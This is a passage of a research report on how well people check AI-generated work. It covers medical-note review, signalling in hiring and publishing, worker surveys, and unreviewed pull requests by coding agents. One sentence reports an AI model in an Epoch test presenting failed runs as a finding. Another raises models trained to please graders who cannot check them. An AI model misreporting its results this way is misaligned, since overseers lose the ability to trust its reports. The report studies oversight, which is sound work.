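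### The case for human review in dictated notes

Human review has worked much better in dictated medical notes. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) discusses AI systems that write up consultations, and cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% as evidence that human review makes a difference. The figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), a study of an older technology. It compared each version of 217 notes that doctors had dictated in 2016 with a careful transcript of the recording. An error was clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone understood the note and so affect the patient's care, which is close to a material error.

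| Version of the note | Notes with at least one clinically significant error | Number of such errors |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition draft | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After a professional transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The percentages are shares of notes with at least one such error. Transcriptionists cut the number of clinically significant errors by 91% before any physician saw the text, and physicians then cut the remainder by about half. The errors that reached physicians may have been harder to catch. Still, the study is much stronger evidence for professional editing than for approval by the person who signs the note.

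It also measured only whether the note matched the dictation. If a doctor dictated the wrong dose and the software transcribed it accurately, the note counted as correct. Even after careful comparison with the recording, two annotators who marked the same 33 notes each missed about a fifth of the errors the other found, though most of the missed errors were minor.

### What separates review that works from review that fails

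The transcriptionists' job was to correct the draft, and they could compare it with the recording. The physicians in the Biro study were answering messages, and had to notice for themselves that a fluent draft needed checking. Speech recognition errors are also often obvious. One draft in the Zhou study turned an instruction to follow up in three to five days into a remark about neck veins. An AI-drafted reply can give the wrong medical advice and still read well.

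Available evidence doesn't help people catch errors if they don't consult it. In *Counting the Bandages*, reviewers corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where they looked up a line that exposed it. All 16 wrong figures that got through were in reviews where they hadn't looked. The mammography readers had the whole image and still missed more cancers where the AI had marked nothing. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, people relied too much on an assistant that supplied its own judgment and reasoning along with the evidence, but showed no sign of over-reliance when it supplied only search results and evidence.

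Omissions are as hard to catch in medical notes as in spreadsheets. In the Zhou study, one doctor prescribed a painkiller every four hours as needed, but "as needed" was missing from every version of the note, including the signed one. Missing words made up 35% of errors in the first drafts and 41% in the signed notes. Omissions may be a bigger problem with newer systems that summarize a conversation. *One note in three* (2026) reviews audits in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of the errors in AI-written medical notes. But O'Kane and colleagues report that AI was less likely than clinicians to omit information, though more likely to invent it.

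### How far the results apply to real offices

The AI was wrong far more often in most of these experiments than it would be in a well-chosen office use. It was wrong in 22% of the physicians' drafts, 30% of the main set of images in the Dratsch experiment, 47% of the cases in the Taib experiment and about half of Shaw and Nave's puzzles. These high error rates exaggerate the total harm from relying on AI, but they may also make reviewers look better at catching errors than they would be in practice, since people tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard researcher quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), makes this point about breast screening, where only about 0.4% of women in a North American population have breast cancer.

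Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones. *Counting the Bandages* set out to compare the two but couldn't, because the AI model that drafted its briefs made no errors of its own in 140 attempts. Errors this rare are hard to study, since researchers would need thousands of outputs to collect enough of them.

The sessions were also short. Dell'Acqua's recruiters worked for about an hour, and their accuracy hardly changed between the first and second halves of the main task. That is little evidence of how a manager reviews AI reports after approving good ones every week for a year. The manager may have stopped reading them closely, or may have learned which sections tend to contain errors.

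Several of the AI systems in these experiments were old or simulated. The recruiters' recommendations came from simple prediction algorithms, Dratsch and colleagues only pretended to use AI, and GPT-4o is far behind the models of late 2026. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes may be more like the one GPT-6 Astra made in the Epoch test, where it presented failed runs as a finding. A reviewer could catch that mistake only by asking why so many runs had returned nothing.

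Participants in all these experiments also knew they had to make a decision about each case, and most could see the AI's output while deciding. The results therefore apply to weak checking, such as that of the lender's manager, who reads the report before passing it on, but not to a report that goes straight into the archive, where nobody would catch an error whether a person or an AI wrote it.

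## Field evidence on polish and effort as signs of quality

People who don't test a report often judge it by signs such as its polish or the effort it seems to have taken. Researchers have measured what happened to some of these signs when AI made them easy to produce. They did this mainly in hiring and scientific publishing, where they could compare large numbers of documents with later outcomes.

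### How a proxy loses its information

A costly signal takes effort or money to produce, but less for people who have the quality that others are looking for. Spence introduced the idea in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), with education as the main example. If less productive people find a degree too much trouble to get, employers can infer that graduates are productive, even if their courses taught them nothing useful.

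Suppose the lender's manager likes reports to include a note explaining every change since the last quarter. An analyst who knows the loan book can write the note in one hour, and one who doesn't needs six. If each would spend up to four hours to earn a reputation for care, only the first will write it, so the manager can tell them apart without checking any figures. Once AI drafts the note in five minutes, both analysts attach one, and the manager can no longer use it to tell them apart.

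Most proxies are less reliable than this, but they can still help a manager decide what to check. Suppose people write 100 reports, of which 10 are faulty, and 80% of the sound reports look polished but only 20% of the faulty ones do. Then 26 reports look rough, including 8 of the faulty ones. A manager who checks only those 26, and catches every fault in them, misses 2 faulty reports. Now suppose AI writes the 100 reports, only 4 are faulty, and all 100 look polished. The manager can still check 26, but has to pick them at random, and so misses about 3 faulty reports on average.

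| Who writes | Faulty reports | Undetected if the manager verifies 26 | Undetected if nobody verifies any |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| AI | 4 | about 3 | 4 |

The AI makes fewer errors, but more errors get past this manager. Its error rate would have to fall to about 2.7% to make up for the lost proxy. If nobody verifies anything, the proxy wasn't helping to find errors, so only the error rate matters.

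### Applications for freelance work

In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Galdin and Silbert studied 2.7 million applications for small coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a website where workers apply with a price and a short letter. Galdin says in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that employers there get around 60 applications within a few minutes, so they have little time to investigate each applicant. Galdin and Silbert had an AI model score letters from 0 to 18, mainly on how well they fitted the job. The website's click records showed how long most workers had spent reading the job post and writing.

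Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the effort a worker put into a letter was a sign of the worker's quality, although workers spent only about a minute and a half on each one. Workers who took longer sent better-tailored letters and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

| | Before ChatGPT | After March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of a letter | 5.2 | 7.5 |
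| Price cut that raised the chance of being hired as much as a one-standard-deviation better score | $26 | $15 |
| Increase in the chance of a five-star result for each extra point, among hired workers | 1.7 percentage points | none |

Scores also varied more in the later period, so the value of a single point fell further, from about $9 to about $3. Among letters that workers wrote with the website's own AI tool, those that took less time tended to score higher. Time spent still predicted five-star results almost as well as before, but employers couldn't see how much time workers had spent.

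Employers seem to have been slow to adjust. They still favored well-tailored letters after the letters had stopped predicting good results, though the later figure is based on only 1,659 hired workers. A manager could likewise keep trusting polished reports for some time after polish has stopped indicating quality, especially if the manager never receives ratings of the work.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, examined 5 million letters on the same website, for jobs in web programming and internet marketing. They measured tailoring more simply, by the keywords a letter shares with the job post. After the website introduced its AI tool in April 2023, the correlation between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer fell by 51%, and the correlation with getting a job offer fell by 79%. Workers' past reviews became slightly more important. Workers sent most of the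 AI drafts with little or no editing. But the same worker was more likely to get an offer after spending longer on the edits, so some useful information about effort still reached employers.

It is less clear how much harm this did. Galdin and Silbert simulated the market as it was before ChatGPT, but without any cover letters. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Employers were hardly worse off, because less able workers tended to charge less, and the combined gains of workers and employers fell by only 1%. The simulation removes the signal completely, which did not happen on the website. Actual results there show little sign of damage. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or in the share of jobs completed, and in Galdin and Silbert's sample the completion rate after ChatGPT was 99% of its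 earlier level. AI may have helped weaker workers do the jobs as well as apply for them.

### Letters to company recruiters

*Labor Market Signals*, by Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 137 students at two Dutch universities had an hour to write a cover letter to one of four large companies, including Philips and PwC. A randomly chosen group could use a free version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5, an older model. Two recruiters from the company graded each letter without knowing whether the student had used ChatGPT.

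ChatGPT raised the letters' grades by 0.22 standard deviations on average, a result of only borderline significance, and by 0.32 near the bottom of the range. Because weaker letters improved most, the letters became more alike, and recruiters could learn less from them about the students who wrote them. However, students with ChatGPT were no more likely to get an interview. ChatGPT improved the openings and closings, but recruiters based their interview decisions mostly on the students' motivation and the letter's clarity, neither of which reliably improved.

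These recruiters partly protected themselves by relying on the parts of a letter that AI couldn't fill with stock phrases. That may be harder now, since newer models write better and can work from a person's files. In the second part of the experiment, 401 recruiters graded some of the letters and did no better than chance at identifying those from students with access to ChatGPT. When they knew which students had access, they gave higher grades to the best letters written without it. Labeling AI work may therefore restore some of the value of a good document that a person wrote without AI.

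Abbas Nejad and colleagues didn't follow the students into jobs, so they couldn't measure how well the letters predicted performance. Their estimate of an economic loss of up to 0.8% comes from a model, not from observed hiring.

### Job posts that cost nothing to write

Effort can also show that someone wanted a document enough to write it. *More, but Worse* (Wiles and Horton, 2024) analyzes a mid-2023 experiment with 181,962 people and firms about to post their first job in an online labor market. The website offered a random group an AI-written first draft, and about three-quarters accepted. Employers who received the offer spent 40% less time writing and were 20% more likely to post a job, but their posts were 18% less likely to lead to a hire. A later version of the paper, *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (2025), puts the reduction in writing time at 44% and the increase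 in posting at 19%. MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts* gives an updated figure of 15% for the fall in hiring per post.

The total number of hires didn't change. If the extra posts had led to no hires and the others had done as well as before, 20% more posts would have lowered the hiring rate per post by 17%, which is close to the fall Wiles and Horton found. AI may therefore not have harmed the posts that employers would have written anyway. But at least some of the extra posts probably led to hires, in which case the others did a little worse. The AI-assisted posts were also more generic. MIT Sloan gives the example of a post that asks for an experienced go-getter with a background in software engineering, instead of a programmer with four years' experience who knows Python and Julia.

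Jobseekers bore most of the losses. Without AI, long posts usually took employers a long time to write, so jobseekers could treat length as a sign that an employer was serious. With AI, the posts employers had spent the least time on attracted more applicants. Wiles and Horton estimate that jobseekers' losses per post were six times the value of the time employers saved.

The same thing could happen inside the lender. When a report takes an analyst two days, colleagues can infer that someone thought it was worth two days' pay. That was never strong evidence of a report's value, since people requested and ignored many reports before AI. But if a report costs nothing to request, colleagues lose even this rough guide to which ones to read. The number of reports could then triple, as in the invented example, without anyone deciding that the lender needs more.

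### Complex prose in research papers

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, looked for a similar change in 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online, usually before peer review). They used a detector that flags abstracts whose word choice resembles AI writing. They measured complexity by sentence and word length, and treated publication in a journal or at a conference as a sign of quality.

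Among papers from 2023 onward without signs of AI use, those with more complex prose were more likely to be published, but among AI-assisted papers, they were less likely to be. Reviewers' scores for all 7,243 submissions to the 2024 ICLR conference showed the same reversal. Researchers who started using AI also posted 36% to 60% more papers, depending on the archive, so editors had more to read just as complex prose was becoming a less reliable sign of quality.

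Complex prose tends to go with lower quality in AI-assisted papers, the reverse of the pattern in papers written without AI. One possible reason is that the detector misses authors who revise AI text heavily. The most complex of the flagged abstracts may then come from authors who pasted in AI text unrevised, and who may have been careless about the research too. A reader who knows that AI helped with a paper could treat complex prose as a warning, but it is a weaker signal for a reader who doesn't know, because the two patterns partly cancel out.

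The study can't show that AI use caused the reversal, since researchers who adopted AI may have differed in other ways. Publication is also a weak test of whether research is right, because peer reviewers miss many planted errors. The data end in June 2024, and Kusumegi and colleagues think later models could strengthen the pattern or reverse it.

### When AI makes a document more informative

AI can make good and bad work harder or easier to tell apart. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, by Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, models a pitch, such as a cover letter or a business proposal, whose quality is the sum of the sender's effort, the sender's expertise, a boost from AI and random noise. In the model, the effect of AI depends on whether experts or novices get the bigger boost. Suppose experts' pitches score 7 on average and novices' score 5. If AI adds 1 point for experts and 2 for novices,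 the gap shrinks from 2 points to 1, and readers find it harder to tell the groups apart. If AI adds 3 points for experts and 1 for novices, the gap grows to 4, and the groups become easier to tell apart, unless the boost also varies a lot from person to person.

In a 2023 experiment, 343 people wrote pitches for jobs or for start-up funding. Each person wrote about a field they had worked in and one they hadn't, first without ChatGPT and then with it. Another 801 people with hiring or investing experience, who knew which pitches involved ChatGPT, estimated how likely each writer was to have worked in the field.

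Cowgill and colleagues report that ChatGPT increased evaluators' errors by 4% to 9%, depending on the measure. The 9% figure is for the logarithm of the squared error. The squared error itself rose only from 0.30 to 0.31, which could easily be chance. An evaluator who answered 50% every time would have had a squared error of 0.25, lower than the real evaluators' error even without ChatGPT. Over the whole experiment, evaluators gave 36% of the experts and 32% of the novices more than a 60% chance of being experts. The pitches therefore contained little usable information that AI could remove.

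The effect also depended on where the writers were from. Among writers from English-speaking countries, ChatGPT helped novices more than experts, and evaluators' errors increased. Among writers from other countries, it helped experts more, and evaluators' errors fell on the logarithmic measure. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that experts could use their knowledge of a field's English vocabulary to get better results from ChatGPT, while novices with weak English could not.

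*Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers' resumes increases hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2025) reports a larger field experiment, in which some of nearly half a million jobseekers got automated help with their résumés. Those who got help were 8% more likely to find work, and Wiles and colleagues found no evidence that it had removed a valuable signal of quality. They argue that clear writing helps employers see what a person can do. But the tool dates from before ChatGPT and only suggested corrections to what people had written. It couldn't invent experience or write a convincing answer for someone who didn't have one.

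AI may help the lender's manager judge a report or make it harder, depending on the same difference. An analyst who has traced every figure can use AI to explain the results clearly, which would make a gap easier to see, but one who has traced nothing can use it to write an explanation that sounds just as confident. The manager learns less from reports because of AI only to the extent that the second analyst gains more from it than the first.

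### How closely internal reports resemble applications and papers

Like the lender's manager, employers, recruiters and editors can't verify most of what they read, and the people who write to them want approval. But researchers could observe their decisions, such as whether to hire or publish. This makes the loss of a proxy for quality easier to detect than in an office, and probably more harmful. If nobody opens a report, no harm is done when polish stops being informative, because nobody was using it to judge the report.

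A risk report is also the work itself, whereas a cover letter may improve while the applicant's programming stays the same. If AI makes risk reports more polished and more accurate, the lender gains, even though polish no longer separates good reports from bad ones. None of these studies tested whether AI assistance changed the accuracy of the documents' statements. Polish and accuracy may not improve together, particularly if developers train models to please graders who can't check the models' work, a problem discussed later. Workers also complain of receiving workslop, AI-generated work that looks finished but doesn't advance the task. The surveys in the next section estimate how common it is.

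When polish and effort no longer indicate quality, readers look for other signs. Employers on Freelancer.com gave more weight to past reviews, and Kusumegi and colleagues expect journal editors to rely more on authors' reputations and institutions. Both signs favor established people over newcomers, but they still give some information about quality. The lender's manager can't judge a new report by the earlier ones, because nobody has tested them.

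The manager may also have less to lose, since it is unclear how well polish ever indicated the accuracy of internal reports. The report with the missing subsidiary, for example, looked fine. The lender could test this by redoing a sample of reports from before it used AI and comparing the error rates of the polished and rough ones. If the rates are about the same, polish was already giving the manager false assurance before AI.

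## What workers and managers say about checking

Many companies have run surveys since 2025 asking whether anyone checks AI output, and the headlines conflict. Cawley (2026), in *'This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem'*, wrote in TechRadar that "barely any workers are verifying information" from AI. A few months earlier, SurveyMonkey (2026) had concluded from a survey with CNBC that workers who use AI "show no signs of overreliance". Much of the conflict arises because the surveys asked different questions of different groups of people.

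### How many people admit to skipping checks

The University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG ran the largest survey on whether workers check AI output, covering more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 (Desmarais, 2025). Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* reports that two-thirds of employees said they had used AI output in their work without evaluating it, and 56% said they had made mistakes at work because of AI.

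Later surveys are smaller. *The Work AI Index 2026* (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people who do most of their work on a computer. Glean, which sells a workplace AI platform, published the results. Resume Now, which sells résumé tools, published the *AI Oversight Gap Report*. Allwork.Space's *86% of U.S. Engineers Use AI but Only 6% Fully Trust It* (2026) covers a survey by Omni Calculator, a calculator website. Clear Spark Digital (2026) asked the general public about AI search tools, not workers about their jobs.

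| Survey | People asked | Date | Answer about checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne and KPMG | Employees in 47 countries | Nov 2024–Jan 2025 | 66% have used AI output without evaluating it |
| Resume Now | 1,012 US workers | Dec 2025 | 40% review output every time, and 25% most of the time |
| Hinds and colleagues | 6,000 workers in the US, UK and Australia | Dec 2025–Jan 2026 | 39% sometimes deliver work they don't fully check |
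| Omni Calculator | Over 400 US engineers and students | Published Feb 2026 | Nearly 90% verify output before relying on it |
| Clear Spark Digital | 2,127 US adults | April 2026 | 17.4% of AI users always verify |

The first figure is compatible with a very careful workforce. Suppose every employee uses AI once a week and evaluates the output 98% of the time. After a year, about 65% of them (1 − 0.98⁵²) will have skipped the evaluation at least once. The survey result would be almost the same if a third of employees never skipped and the rest skipped half the time, but 33% of outputs would then go unevaluated instead of 2%. Asking people whether they have ever skipped a check is therefore a poor measure of how much work goes unchecked. For the same reason, few people can truthfully say that they always verify, even if most nearly always do.

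Resume Now asked the more useful question of how often people review AI output. Its headline figure, the 35% who "rarely or only occasionally" do so, combines 18% who usually trust the output as it is with 17% who review it only when something seems off. But it is unclear who answered. Only 40% of the sample had used AI tools for work, so if everyone answered, most of the answers were guesses about what people would do.

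"Review" also means less than "verify". The lender's manager, who read the draft risk report and fixed two sentences, could truthfully claim to review every report. Engineers may report more checking partly because they can redo a calculation by hand, which is verification as this report uses the word.

The most quoted figure from Hinds and colleagues is that 69% of AI users admit to "botshitting", which they define as delivering AI work that one hasn't verified, doesn't fully understand or can't stand behind. However, the behaviors they list include using tools the employer hasn't approved (38%) and blaming AI for one's own mistakes (28%), so someone who uses an unapproved tool but checks everything would apparently count. The answers about individual behaviors are more informative. Besides the 39% who sometimes don't fully check their work, 41% sometimes deliver AI work they couldn't explain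 if asked, and 12% knowingly deliver output they believe is wrong.

Among people who use AI for at least half of their working time, 54% deliver work they couldn't explain, compared with 24% of light users. Heavy users have more chances to slip, so this doesn't show that they take less care over each document. The share of people who sometimes deliver work they don't fully check also varies by industry, from 28% in professional services, such as law and accounting, to 32% in healthcare and 42% in construction. This fits the deterrence condition, since a lawyer or nurse may lose a career over a mistake. But people with more to lose may also be less willing to admit carelessness.

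Researchers can get clearer answers by asking about particular occasions. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) collected 936 examples of AI use from 319 knowledge workers for *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, a Microsoft Research study. People reported less critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI, and more when they had more confidence in themselves. The first result resembles Dell'Acqua's model, in which recruiters stop checking once they expect the AI to be right. But these are people's own accounts of how hard they thought, and thinking critically about an answer doesn't always include testing it.

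### Who answers, and who pays for the survey

The surveys sample very different groups of workers. Hinds and colleagues found that 87% of their respondents used AI at work. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* reports that when Gallup surveyed 23,068 US employees in August 2025, only 45% said they used it at least a few times a year. AI use has grown since then, but most of the gap is probably because Hinds and colleagues surveyed computer-based workers. Many surveys also recruit through online panels that people choose to join. Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI* reduces this self-selection bias by using a panel recruited from a random sample of addresses. It found that 20% of workers said AI now does most or all of some task that they or their team used to give to another person. Epoch AI didn't ask whether anyone checks the results.

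People also tend to make themselves look good in surveys, as Hinds and colleagues acknowledge. Because of this, admissions of skipping checks are more believable than claims of diligence, and the true share of workers who sometimes skip them is probably higher than the share who admit it. However, respondents who click at random can inflate small percentages such as the 12%.

Sponsors' interests affect which results they emphasize. Glean's press release, *Workers say AI saves 11 hours a week*, attributes the loss of AI's benefits to a lack of context, and Glean sells software that gives AI access to a company's information. Hinds and colleagues also argue that more capable tools make people sloppier, citing the 92% of Claude users and 71% of ChatGPT users who admit to botshitting at least monthly. But only 0.5% of Claude users use Claude alone, and on average they use four other AI tools,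 so the survey can't link their lapses to any one tool.

Resume Now, which sells nothing to guard against AI errors, has published findings that seem to conflict. Eight months after its report on missing oversight, it found that 97% of workers turn first to their own judgment, or to coworkers or managers, when making a decision, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Workplace Trust in AI*. The findings can both be true, because an analyst may decide what a risk report should cover without consulting AI and then fail to check the query that AI wrote for it.

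### Workslop and what it costs

The best-known survey of workslop is by BetterUp Labs, part of a workplace consulting firm, and the Stanford Social Media Lab. They surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers in August and September 2025 and published the results in the *Harvard Business Review*. Quartz's *'You've been workslopped'* reports that 40% had received workslop in the past month, and that each case took nearly two hours to deal with. The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds* reports that respondents estimated 15.4% of the work content they received was workslop.

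Fortune (2025) puts the cost of workslop at $186 per employee per month, or more than $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people. These figures are roughly consistent only if the $186 applies to the about 40% of employees who receive workslop. The total is then about $8.9 million a year, or about $75 a month averaged across all employees. If the $186 applied to every employee, the total would be $22.3 million a year. The estimate relies on people's memory of how long they spent on each case.

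Liebscher and colleagues (2026) surveyed a representative sample of 962 US desk workers for *Workslop*. They found that 38% had received workslop, a share similar to the first survey's, and that these recipients lost about 3.4 hours a month on average. But 52.7% of respondents said they had sent at least some workslop, whereas in the first survey 18% of AI users said they had sent AI content that was "unhelpful, low effort or low quality", according to Briefly's *AI "workslop" is crushing workplace efficiency, study finds*. Someone who sent workslop once in a year would count towards the higher figure, so it may mean only that occasional lapses are common.

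Other estimates of lost time are much higher because they include the time users spend fixing their own AI drafts. According to Tech Newsday's *Survey shows workers spend up to 4.5 hours a week*, business users of AI said in a survey by the software company Zapier that they spent about 4.5 hours a week cleaning up AI output. Much of that may be ordinary editing, which people also do to their own writing.

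None of these figures accounts for the time AI saves. If an analyst saves five hours by using AI to write a poor draft, and a colleague spends two hours fixing it, the company still saves three hours. People also spent time fixing bad work before AI, so the relevant figure is the increase in that time, which the surveys don't measure.

A bigger problem for unchecked work is that recipients can report only the workslop they recognize. They don't spend time repairing a report that seems fine, so the measured cost of workslop could fall either because AI output improved or because recipients became less attentive.

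Recipients may also misjudge where bad work came from. De Fine Licht (2026) points out in *AI Workslop* that they may have to tell workslop from ordinary poor human work, and that workslop doesn't prove laziness. The same hollow document could come from someone who made no effort or from a conscientious worker with too little time or knowledge to do better.

Allwork.Space's *55% of Employees Receive AI “Workslop” From Managers or Supervisors* (2026) reports on a survey sponsored by Zety, whose *Workslop Trust Report* explains that the survey questioned only workers who had already encountered workslop. The 55% is therefore a share of those workers, not of all employees. If they make up about 40% of workers, then about 22% of all workers have received workslop from a manager. That is still notable, since staff may find it hard to send a manager's work back.

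### Reviews that leaders believe in

Managers and staff give different accounts of how much checking goes on. In September 2026, TRADESAFE, a safety equipment supplier, surveyed 514 US workers in manufacturing, construction, logistics and similar fields about safety documents, such as instructions for shutting down a machine before repairs. *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (Tilo, 2026) reports the shares who said someone independently reviews AI-drafted documents before use.

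| Role | Say AI drafts get an independent review |
|---|---|
| Company leaders | 74% |
| Supervisors and managers | 52% |
| Frontline workers | 36% |
| Safety professionals | 23% |

Frontline workers may not see the reviews, but that explanation is less likely for the safety professionals, who would normally do them. Only about 200 respondents said their organization uses AI for these documents, so the figure for each role may depend on a few dozen answers, but a gap of 51 points is too large to ignore. Leaders who overestimate how much checking takes place will also underestimate how much they rely on the AI being right.

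Executives can reasonably be confident in AI while knowing that it makes mistakes, for example if they know of one error in a thousand documents. *Executives trust AI despite errors, Workiva survey finds* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 84% of respondents were at least somewhat confident in the accuracy of AI output without human review, while 26% said internal audits had caught AI mistakes before they reached the board or the public. The other 74% are harder to interpret, because they may include companies without errors as well as companies whose auditors never looked for them.

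Other surveys cover mistakes that were discovered later. The research company GWI found that 56% of UK business leaders had made a major decision based on an AI insight that turned out to be wrong or misleading (Woollacott, 2026, *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*). Databox (2026), which sells data software, found that 74% of business users had made a decision or shared work based on an AI-generated number later found to be wrong. Both figures are shares of people rather than decisions, and they include only discovered errors. Many leaders have presumably also based a major decision on a person's faulty analysis, but the surveys give no figure for that.

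Woollacott adds that some of these leaders use one AI system to check another. These leaders could say that every output gets checked, even though no person has looked at it. Whether such checks work depends largely on how correlated the two systems' errors are, which a later section covers.

### Whether people treat human work differently

Few surveys compare how closely the same people check AI work and work by other people. Founder Reports' *Nearly Half of U.S. Workers Have Had to Fix a Coworker’s AI-Generated* is an exception. In its April 2026 survey of 2,078 employed US adults, 77% said they review coworkers' AI-assisted work more carefully, including 36% who review it "much more carefully". If these answers are accurate, moving from human to AI work could raise the share of errors caught in offices where colleagues read each other's work.

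But readers can take extra care only if they know AI was involved. Fortune's *Workers are lying less about AI* (2026) reports that in a survey of 2,037 US workers by the software company WalkMe, 32.5% admitted to passing off AI-generated work as their own, down from 48.7% a year earlier. Readers who are more careful than usual may also still not be very careful. A colleague who normally skims a report in two minutes and spends four on an AI-assisted one still won't rerun the query behind it. Records of what people edit and approve, covered in the next section, are better evidence of how carefully they check than their own descriptions.

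TRADESAFE also compared blame for human and AI work by randomly assigning respondents one of three versions of a scenario about a faulty safety procedure. In the first, a person had written the procedure; in the second, AI had drafted it and someone had reviewed it; in the third, AI had drafted it and nobody had reviewed it. Of those who read that an unreviewed AI draft had caused a serious injury, 56% held company leaders or the safety department responsible, and 9% blamed the employee who had handled the document. The share blaming leaders or the safety department was 49% for the human-written procedure and 39% for the reviewed AI draft.

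If the three groups were about equal in size, the difference between 56% and 49% could easily be chance, but the difference between 56% and 39% probably isn't. So respondents seem to have cared more about whether someone reviewed the AI's draft than about whether a person or an AI wrote the procedure. This suggests that leaders who skip the review can't expect staff to accept the AI as an excuse, though respondents' opinions don't determine legal liability.

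People are more willing to use that excuse for themselves. When AI-generated work fails, 40% of the workers surveyed by Hinds and colleagues blame the AI and 29% blame themselves. Clear rules could settle responsibility in advance, but only 18% of TRADESAFE's respondents said their workplace has a formal policy on who is responsible for errors in AI-assisted safety documents.

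## Records from organizations that already use AI

Logs and administrative records avoid the main weakness of surveys because they show what people did rather than what they remember or admit. But they cover only actions that leave a trace, such as an edit, an approval or a comment. If a manager forwards an AI draft unchanged, the log looks the same whether the manager tested every figure or never opened the file. Edits can also mislead, since a log of the lender's risk report would show the manager's two edits even though nobody had tested the property figure.

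The people in most of these records also chose whether to use AI, and for which tasks. A difference between AI and human work may therefore come from who uses AI and what they use it for.

### Code that nobody reviews

Software has the most detailed records. Programmers usually propose changes to shared code as pull requests, which colleagues can review before someone merges them into the code. Websites such as GitHub store each proposal, the comments on it and the decision. AI coding agents now submit pull requests too. Greptile's *Lessons Learned About Coding Agents from Millions of AI-Generated PR's* reports that, in data from 65,000 organizations, the share of pull requests detectably written by agents rose from under 1% in February 2025 to 27.6% in April 2026.

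In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that 61% of 33,596 pull requests by agents in fairly popular GitHub projects had no recorded review. Much of that is due to the kind of project that uses agents. The result is different in projects where both agents and people submitted code, as these shares calculated from the study's counts show.

| Pull requests | Number | No review | Only AI reviewed it | At least one person reviewed it |
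|---|---|---|---|---|
| By agents, all projects | 33,596 | 61% | 23% | 16% |
| By agents, projects with both | 9,616 | 29% | 41% | 30% |
| By people, projects with both | 5,574 | 35% | 35% | 31% |

Within the same projects, people reviewed about 30% of the pull requests written by AI agents and about the same share of those written by people. About 26% of human comments on agents' code were instructions to an AI agent, for example to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% of comments on people's code. Duma and colleagues counted short remarks such as "thanks" as human review, so the 30% includes some reviews in which nobody examined the code closely.

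Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, followed projects over time. Among merged pull requests from AI agents, the share with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, which is also the usual rate for human code. However, for 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work. The comparable figure for human code was 21.5%.

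Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' code gets more independent review than human code if the developer who instructed the agent counts as a reviewer, and less if that developer counts as the author. One reason to count the developer as a reviewer is that they didn't write the code and can see its mistakes with fresh eyes. But a developer who forgot to mention something in the instructions, as the lender's analyst might forget the subsidiary, is unlikely to notice that it is missing from the result, which is a reason to count them as the author.

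Newer samples are small and show less review. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* reports that 44.3% of 230 agent pull requests merged in May and early June 2026 had no human reviewer. In a sample of 268 from mid-July to mid-August, Amplifying found 54.5%. The rise may only reflect a different mix of agents, because the unreviewed share in the earlier sample ranged from 12% for Cursor to 67% for Claude Code. Amplifying also included projects with as few as ten "stars" (users' bookmarks), while Duma and colleagues required at least 100. The 2026 estimates of code merged without human review range from about 14% to about 55%, and nobody has explained the gap.

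A decision to merge code is a weak sign of its quality. Hassan (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, found that open-source projects merged 83.8% of 567 pull requests written with Claude Code, and 54.9% of those without further changes, so maintainers accepted about 46% of all the pull requests exactly as submitted. Probably some of that code was right and some had faults that nobody looked for. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes in which merging was a weak indicator of the code's later quality. Lines reports in *Why AI-assisted PRs merge at half the rate of human code* that, at companies, AI-assisted pull requests merge at less than half the human rate. The lower rate could mean worse code or stricter reviewers.

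### Whether reviewers become less careful

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents between January and July 2025. From the first half of each person's reviews to the second, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% of reviews, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Most of the other reviews contained only comments. Between people's earliest and latest reviews, comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

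Approval of human code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't simply getting more lenient. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, because a reviewer who had good reason to trust the agents would approve more often but inspect as closely as before. That inference is doubtful because reviewers mostly comment when they find something to criticize, so better code would also produce more approvals and fewer comments. All the main agents received updates during 2025, and the study did not measure whether their code improved.

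The median time from submission to review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. This doesn't measure how long anyone spent reading, so the increase fits a growing backlog better than more careful review. These findings are consistent with the trend that Agarwal and colleagues found, because people may review more of the agents' code while giving each change less attention.

### Faults that appear later

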